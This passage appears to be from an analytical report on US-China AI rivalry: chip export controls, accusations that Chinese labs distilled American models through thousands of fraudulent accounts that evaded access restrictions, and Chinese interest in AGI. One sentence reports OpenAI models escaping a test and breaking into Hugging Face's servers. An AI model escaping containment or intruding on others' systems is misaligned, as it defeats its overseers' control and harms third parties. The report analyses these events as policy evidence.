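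The two chip claims have different legal implications. If Moonshot bought the servers, it obtained hardware that the US bars from sale to Chinese companies. If it only rented time on someone else's servers in Thailand, it may have broken no rule, depending on who owned them and what the owner knew. In the quoted remarks, Kratsios gave no number of chips, date or supplier, and he said only that Moonshot "likely" trained K3 on those chips, which is the most important claim about K3. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported the next day that the government was still investigating. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, which doesn't settle whether Moonshot had the chips.

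### The American and Chinese shares

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points. ChinaTalk counts both smuggled and rented chips and estimates about 14 percent, or 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents.

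The most recent and best estimate of where the chips are is from Epoch AI. In October 2026, it used customs records and production data to calculate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's count is similar, with 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 9 percent of the total. A Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the officials counted 16-bit calculations, that is about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's count.

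The United States therefore has about seven times as much AI compute within its borders as China does. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the ratio to about five to one. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

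### Did the controls fail, or do they bind?

People have used DeepSeek to argue both that export controls failed and that they are holding China back. In the collection edited by Froman, Rush Doshi described what he called the "hypers", who thought DeepSeek had either obtained chips despite the controls or innovated around them. Better enforcement would slow Chinese developers down if they are succeeding with smuggled chips, but even perfect enforcement would achieve little if they can succeed without the restricted chips.

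The controls failed altogether only if Chinese models are about as good as they would have been with free access to Nvidia's best chips. V3 isn't evidence of this, since its H800s were legal. Kimi K3 is a better test, since it came out almost three years after the US closed the H800 loophole and was still only about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. But if Kratsios is right about the GB300s, K3 is an example of evading the controls, not of building a good model without restricted chips.

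For the controls to bind, Chinese developers must also want more chips than they can get, American rules must be the main reason they can't get them, and more chips must lead to better models or more users.

There is good evidence that China is short of AI chips. Before R1 made him famous, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the chip ban, not money. Huawei's chief executive told Chinese state media in June 2025 that the US was exaggerating his company's chip achievements, according to the Reuters headline in Moolenaar's letter. Both had reasons to say so. Liang might have wanted Beijing's help, and Huawei might have wanted Washington to worry less. But the behavior of buyers and officials also suggests a shortage. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few companies would pay if they had enough chips. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials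 asked the US to loosen its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Patel and colleagues had identified as Huawei's bottleneck.

The shortage isn't due only to American rules. Chinese companies have less capital than their American rivals, and Beijing turned away the H20 when the US allowed its sale again. Beijing seems willing to accept a worse shortage now to build up its own chipmakers. Developers would probably choose differently, since Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company had tried to use Huawei's chips.

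It is harder to show that the shortage has made Chinese models much worse. Chinese developers have about a seventh of America's compute at home, but have stayed roughly four to seven months behind American ones since late 2025. Repeating what others have done takes less compute, so the controls may affect the quality of Chinese models less than the number of users Chinese companies can serve and experiments they can run. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to Froman's collection, wrote that export controls "generally just buy you time". The evidence supports this view better than either of the stronger ones, because the controls have cut China's supply of chips substantially but delayed its best models by months at most.

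Officials in Washington have also begun to question whether chips are the right target. *China's use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026) reported that Luong, in her paper for the Review Commission, argued that the controls were "not well suited" to a different Chinese advantage, the industrial data that factories produce when they use AI. In November 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission addressed self-sufficiency in "Silicon to Sovereignty", a chapter on what it calls China's "bid to control" the AI stack. China is still far from self-sufficient in chips. Epoch AI expects that Huawei could produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it had to rely solely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

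## The evidence that Chinese models were distilled from American ones

A developer that is short of chips can save compute by training its model on the answers of a better one. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused at least six Chinese developers of doing this without permission. There is good evidence that Chinese developers collected American models' answers in bulk, and they very probably trained on them. There is much less evidence that this explains why their models are only a few months behind American ones.

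### What a developer can learn through a paid interface

American companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. A developer can save the answers as training data. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in its original sense isn't possible this way, because it needs the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible next word, which an API does not provide. The customer also never receives the model's parameters, which for a leading model fill a file of several terabytes.

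The answers are still useful at several stages of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to write practice problems and solutions, spell out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data, and grade attempts by the model being trained. Many American companies hide their models' full reasoning from customers, partly because it is such good training material.

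Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the answers help most in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate good examples. A typical collection has about a million prompts. Training on it can quickly get a model started in a subject where it is weak, but the developer must then do a lot of reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes to generating the model's own attempts.

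DeepSeek openly tried distillation by training small versions of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the results as percentages.

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
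| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95 percent of R1's score on MATH, but only 69 percent of its score on GPQA Diamond. Without distillation, a model would usually need several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same science score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. A developer can therefore do very well on one test without making a model that is good in general.

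### Ordinary use, breach of contract and theft

Much distillation is routine. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, could legally use data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and did so in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

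OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't let customers use their models' answers to build competing products. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that all three companies had judged the Chinese activity a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation" (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a developer there also has to get an account under false pretences. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried about the ban on building competitors in 2022 and 2023, but that no company took action against the smaller ones.

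Theft in the usual sense means taking something secret. Toner's examples include an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many about its AI chips. A distiller takes no files, and someone pays for the model's answers. Toner allows that recreating a competitor's training data this way could still count as acquiring trade secrets improperly.

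Officials and commentators often ignore these distinctions. When OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in February 2026, the think tank FDD titled its brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", although the passage it quoted mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions. CNAS defines "adversarial" distillation as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction, so the term would not cover a French company that did the same thing.

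### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

In the week after R1's release, David Sacks and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, but they didn't publish their evidence. Three months later the House Select Committee on China, relying on OpenAI and other American companies, called the accusation "highly likely" to be true. By April 2026, Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute was telling the same committee as a fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". His institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* traces the charge to press reports about OpenAI and to the committee's own conclusion, so the claim had become more certain without new first-hand evidence of how R1 was trained.

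OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the committee on February 12, 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had begun raising concerns in private soon after R1 came out (Taipei Times (2026)). It also said that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect American models' answers for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

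This is evidence of an attempt to distill, from a company that was able to observe it. It doesn't show how much data DeepSeek collected or which of its models benefited. V3's training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which may explain some of the resemblance without deliberate distillation. OpenAI's charge and DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned to reason could both be true, because DeepSeek could have invented a good training method and also taken data from OpenAI.

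### Anthropic's count

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on February 23, 2026. The company reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million more exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, collected the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and warned that nobody outside Anthropic had verified them.

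| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Anthropic's link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions | Account data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer use, vision | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Account data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |
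| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Coding and long tasks | Operators described as affiliated |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their systems. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and saw it move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but few would send such repetitive requests from so many coordinated accounts. Anthropic published no logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution, though the evidence it describes is specific and the three cases support each other.

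The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek, which Anthropic listed first, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total in February. Its 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, one of his own institute's models, contained 20 billion. He wrote that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but that using it well is a research problem, because answers from the wrong teacher model can make the student model worse.

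Anthropic went further than its evidence when it wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on American models, because traffic records can't establish that. Like OpenAI and Google, Anthropic competes with the developers it accused. It also supports export controls, and it used the finding to argue that Chinese progress was no sign that the controls had failed. These interests don't make its figures wrong, but Anthropic benefits if readers attribute a large share of that progress to distillation.

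### The dispute over Fable and Kimi K3

In April 2026 the White House adopted the companies' case when Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On July 22, less than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. He called this "stealing proprietary US technology". Jacob Helberg, who had helped write the Review Commission's call for a Manhattan Project and was now an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3.

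Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he wrote, and suggested this was a Guinness World Record. Other AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

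The release dates weaken Kratsios's claim, though less than Xian suggested. The blogger scaling01 put Fable's release 37 days before K3's, not 15. Either gap was too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on Fable's answers, but a few weeks might have been enough to add some of them during fine-tuning, which comes near the end of training. Lambert thought the timing meant that Fable probably had no effect on K3. He also rejected the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that Chinese developers were using the strongest American models during reinforcement learning, saying this would be too expensive and wouldn't help much.

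Xian's reply does not rule out that Moonshot used older versions of Claude, as Anthropic alleged in February. That allegation is much more plausible than the one about Fable.

### The September advisory

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens" since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They repeated the charge about K3, this time stating plainly that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train it. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

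The agencies have sources that companies and academics lack, and they wrote their advisory to help American companies defend themselves, not to prove a case in public. But some of what they published can be checked, and not all of it is convincing. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3". At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.1, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give. For Moonshot they list GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been of little use for training newer ones, and gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have distilled without unauthorised access because OpenAI lets anyone download it.

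The list looks like a collection of models that Chinese developers used at some point, with the purposes added later. That would still be evidence of widespread use, but it is poor evidence about which answers went into which model, and the agencies' claim about the "core" depends on that. They inferred the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale does show that the companies expected to gain something, and CNAS argues similarly that the effort would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. But buying answers is cheap compared with building a data centre, so even a modest improvement could justify it.

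Five months earlier, Toner had read the public evidence differently, telling the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in China's ability to follow American companies so quickly. Her conclusion is better supported unless the agencies had learned a great deal since then, and they did not show that they had.

### The House committees' finding

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China went almost as far in their joint report of November 20. Their third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. In the foreword, the two chairmen wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

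The committees sent requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. These companies use Chinese models but would not know how Moonshot or DeepSeek had trained them. As evidence of extraction, the chairmen cite federal investigations, and their listed sources include the September advisory, classified briefings and talks with American AI developers. The finding therefore seems to rest largely on the same accusers as before. Members of Congress may have seen better evidence in secret, and the report has a classified annex. But they had already named unauthorised distillation as a concern when they announced the investigation in April, so it is not surprising that they found it.

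The accusations had also shifted from companies to the Chinese government. Anthropic accused three companies of breaking its terms, the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of such campaigns, and the chairmen said Beijing itself was using what had been stolen. A government can know about a practice and tolerate it without directing it, and none of the published evidence shows an official ordering a company to distill a model.

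### Does distillation explain the narrow gap?

If Chinese models got most of their ability from copying, they should do well on familiar kinds of tasks, where a developer can easily collect good answers, and worse on new ones. Kratsios made a similar prediction in his April memo. According to ASIS International's summary, he expected distilled products to appear to match American ones on "select benchmarks". Several results fit this pattern. DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics but not on CAISI's private programming test or the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and K3 was much better at building websites than at hacking. Lambert adds that American models are far ahead on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics.

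Tuning models for well-known tests or spending scarce chips on the skills customers pay for would also produce this pattern. CNAS, which takes the threat very seriously, concedes that the results are "equally consistent" with a decision to prioritize those skills.

Hacking is a better test because Anthropic kept its best hacking model from the public. If Chinese developers depended on American models, they should have been slow to match it. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close within about five months, mainly through more reinforcement learning. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and of using Claude, so it may have had help. But that help can't easily explain a skill that American companies try to stop their models from demonstrating.

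The timing of China's progress only loosely fits the claim that distillation drove it. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between American and Chinese models grew from about three points in January 2025 to about nine in November, during the same months in which the agencies say Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were distilling American models. The gap then fell to about five points with K3. SCSP warns that convergence "does not establish causation".

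Distillation could still matter a lot. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and guesses that distillation saves several-fold in compute but probably not tenfold. If it saves a factor of three, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, then distillation equals about a year of that progress, which is longer than China's whole lag. This calculation is generous, because Epoch AI's examples are mostly small models learning from larger ones, and American companies get some of the same benefit by distilling their own unreleased models. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily express the effect as a lag in months.

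Even then, much of what Chinese developers have done would need another explanation. A company can't get a base model with trillions of parameters by asking Claude questions. It has to gather trillions of tokens of text, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and then run its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek designed and published its own compressed attention and its own way of balancing experts. Chan points to DeepSeek's later "sparse attention", which Z.ai adopted, and to Moonshot's method for handling up to a million tokens more efficiently. He told the Select Committee that distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress.

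Some observers in China think their industry leans on copying. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University saying that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS also suggests that Chinese companies buy less expert-written training data than American ones because they take it from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that if they could no longer distill, a Chinese data industry would soon grow, and the loss would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent start-ups. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that Chinese progress wouldn't stop or slow substantially, although it credits distillation with a very useful head start in reasoning. Lambert thinks the benefit is shrinking as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so developers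 may learn as much from open models that anyone can use.

Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' answers, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cutting Chinese developers off from American models would be a cruder test, because if they depend on those models, their lag should grow. American companies haven't managed to cut them off. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened its checks on new accounts, but it then attributed more exchanges to Alibaba in six weeks that spring than it had to the other three companies combined.

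## Evidence on whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to race China to AGI, but it offered little evidence that China was racing too. Better evidence is that Chinese officials have used a term for AGI since 2017 and that several Chinese companies openly want to build it. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how one translates the term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which can mean human-level AI or just general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many jobs instead of one.

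### What Chinese leaders have written

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its research subjects included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", according to the translation in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between two fictional speakers, a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic argues that officials at the time of the plan mostly backed narrower uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and that the government's AI "megaproject" cost only about $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects.

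The Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, first used the term at a meeting in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when it called for the "development of artificial general intelligence" and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. It said general-purpose AI was at an "early" stage. Party newspapers often clarify the leadership's announcements this way, so the article is a useful guide to what the Politburo meant, though it is only one source.

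In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, President Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI and told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He asked for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software that China could control itself. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, calls this "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". But none of the phrases it quotes from Xi contains the term AGI, and they would fit a plan for better chips and factory software equally well.

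In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set targets for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also wants China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The numerical targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with models that never reach human level.

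The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan refers to AGI in a single phrase, which the writer Johanna Costigan translates as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's work report for 2026, published the same month, does not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that leaders think AGI is worth pursuing but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

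The most striking text is also the latest, an essay on global AI governance that *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published on November 16, 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. But some readers may take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

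The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of what party writers fear than of what the government is building. It never uses the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and offers no plan to develop AGI. It also serves China's diplomacy by criticising "unilateral" export controls and praising the AI cooperation organisation that China helped set up in Shanghai in 2026. Even so, its warning about an intelligence explosion makes little sense from someone who sees AI only as a way to improve factory software.

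### One term with two meanings

Experts in the DigiChina collection translate the same phrase from the Five-Year Plan differently. Costigan chooses "general-purpose AI" because 通用 describes how widely something can be used. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that the plan calls for efforts to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. Each translation is defensible, but a reader who sees only Triolo's will think that AGI in the American sense is written into Chinese policy.

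Chinese writers do use the term in the stronger sense. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, *Qiushi*'s website published the commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026). It reports Elon Musk's view that people might lose control of AI once someone achieves 通用人工智能. The term can hardly mean a chatbot that does many jobs there. The *Qiushi* essay of November, however, calls AI a 通用 disruptive technology, where 通用 plainly means "general-purpose".

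The context usually makes the meaning clear. If an official contrasts the term with specialised AI, or lists it beside hospitals and traffic management, it probably means general-purpose AI. If a writer mentions human-level abilities or loss of control, it probably means AGI. Officials could also have avoided the ambiguity by writing "strong AI". The computer scientist Gao Wen did this in the *People's Daily* in February 2025, when he said the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI. Gao once briefed Xi on AI, so at least one scientist with access to the leadership thinks in those terms.

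The choice of translation also affects how many government AGI programmes China seems to have. Jamestown counts a 2023 competition in Anhui province with more than 300 project teams, and another in Inner Mongolia with over 120 companies. Both were "innovation application" competitions with 通用人工智能 in their names. Given the number of entrants, they were more likely contests for useful products built on language models than attempts to build AGI.

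The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is stronger evidence. It was founded in 2020, with backing from the city government and two national ministries, to research agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2022 it became the host of a national laboratory for general AI. The state therefore funds some research on human-level AI, however one translates the Five-Year Plan.

### What the companies want

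The aims of Chinese developers are much clearer. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said, "Our destination is AGI." ChinaTalk reports that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, considers AGI the only thing worth working on over the coming decade. In early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's ultimate goal because he thought it would create the world's largest industry. He expected AGI to perform more than 80 percent of what people can do, and wages make up about half of the world's economic output. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

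Not everyone in the industry agreed. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI", and the start-up 01.AI gave up building its own foundation models. Executives also have a reason to sound ambitious about AGI, because it attracts investors and engineers. Jamestown goes too far when it cites Wu's September speech as a sign that the "Party-state" now views general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Wu runs a private company and wasn't speaking for the government.

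Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has since committed money to the goal. Its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in a July 2026 letter about a two-year "Touch High" plan for AGI research, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) lists the plan's four parts as long tasks, autonomous teams of agents, fully self-training models, and safety. Two days before the letter, Z.ai had sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion, or about $4 billion, which it intended to spend by the end of 2027. The plan was therefore also a message to new shareholders, but the company does have the money to spend. Jiang's *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (2026) described the company as putting AGI ahead of quick profits.

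### How much money is going into AGI

In early 2025 ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued that investors didn't share the founders' ambition. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese start-up was then worth more than $3.3 billion. Z.ai's share sale alone later raised more than that, so the argument is much weaker now. The gap with the United States is still wide, but its size depends on the measure. The first row below comes from Stanford HAI and the others from ChinaTalk, with the ratios calculated from their figures.

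| Kind of spending | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Big company's investment in a start-up | Alibaba in Moonshot, $1 billion | Microsoft in OpenAI, $14 billion | 14 to 1 |
| Big company's yearly capital spending | Alibaba's plan from 2025, $17.5 billion | Amazon in 2024, $77.8 billion | 4.4 to 1 |
| Largest announced programme, per year | Bank of China, $28 billion | Stargate, $100 billion | 3.6 to 1 |

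The first ratio makes China look least interested, partly because Stanford's figure for private investment leaves out state funding and what Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own profits. The last row makes China look more interested than it probably is. The Bank of China's programme covers robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials as well as chips and AI models, while ChinaTalk describes Stargate as an attempt to build as much compute for AGI as possible. Both programmes were also only announcements, so the money may arrive late or not at all. American spending has grown since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

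Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much the state spends on AGI. William Hannas, a former CIA analyst who collects Chinese funding documents, told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of that spending goes to alternatives to large language models, such as AI based on the brain. He based the estimate on the number of funding items he had seen, so a few large grants could make the true share very different.

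After the Politburo's statement, China's industry ministry invited bids for work on 通用人工智能 (which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI), including data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The same funding round also covered humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, which suggests that officials saw 通用人工智能 as one promising technology among several.

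No public evidence shows a central project that pools China's chips, money and best researchers to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke looked for signs of one in 2025 and reported in The Wire China that they had found none. The government mostly uses incentives. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, writes that it offers cheap electricity to buyers of Chinese chips and favours domestic products in its own purchasing, but doesn't tell companies which models to build. A secret project remains possible, but it would have to compete with DeepSeek and Alibaba for scarce chips, and a large one would be hard to hide from them.

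### CSET's studies of Chinese research

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, published in 2023 by Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined Chinese scientific papers for work that might lead to AGI. The team drew up a dozen categories of such work, including reasoning, memory, robotics and chips modelled on the brain. They searched Chinese and English databases for papers from 2018 to 2022, had an expert judge the results, and found more papers by following the researchers behind the most interesting ones. This produced 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. The papers covered every category, and 61 discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem. The team concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

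The study shows that many Chinese scientists work on problems related to AGI, but not how important that work is in China, because the researchers excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as drones and self-driving cars. They also didn't count similar papers from other countries. Some of their categories, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning, would include many papers from any country with strong AI research. CSET acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the expert's choices and that human cognition may not be the quickest route to AGI.

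The researchers trace about 70 percent of the papers to five institutions in Beijing. This figure is probably too high because they added up the institutions' totals, which counts a paper twice if its authors work at two of them. Two of the five, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the academy's university, have close ties.

CSET's second study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes two projects in the same high-tech zone in Wuhan. The Institute of Automation and Huawei are building what they call a general AI platform for the city's industry, using a large model named Zidong Taichu. A group from Peking University is making a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that officials could use to test policies and watch for unrest. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs Beijing's general AI institute. He believes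 AI must be "embodied", learning by acting in a real or simulated world, before it can become truly general. On this theory, putting AI into a city's factories and services is itself a way to build AGI.

If the theory is right, adoption and AGI research would be hard to tell apart in China, and American analysts who look only at large language models would miss much of the effort. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had already described Chinese doubts that language models alone would lead to general AI.

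The evidence for Wuhan comes mostly from local newspapers, city officials and the institutes themselves, all of whom want the project to sound important. The study includes no independent test of the simulator. It also translates 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", the stronger reading, even though a "general AI platform" for industry could be a general-purpose one. The prediction that Beijing will extend the project nationwide rests on China's habit of trying policies in one city first and on one institute's slogan about "serving the whole country".

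Wuhan's computing power is also modest. Its AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If officials counted 16-bit calculations, that is about as much as 400 of Nvidia's H100s, or a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Local officials expected the city's computing centres to reach a combined 30,000 petaflops in 2025, but those centres also serve genetics laboratories, aerospace companies and hundreds of other customers. Wuhan is evidence that some state-funded scientists are seriously trying a different route to AGI, and that Beijing has not yet committed many resources to it.

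### Is AGI a national aim, or does adoption come first?

Jamestown and CSET both think AGI is a national aim. Jamestown cites the 2017 plan, which listed general AI among its research goals. It reads later phrases such as "new generation AI" as including that goal, so Xi could endorse AGI without naming it. It also cites local programmes, companies' ambitions and the AI Plus plan. It argues that frontier research and adoption support each other, because adoption brings in money and public support while research gives China technology that no foreign government can cut off. If so, a policy of spreading AI through the economy would not be evidence against a policy of building AGI.

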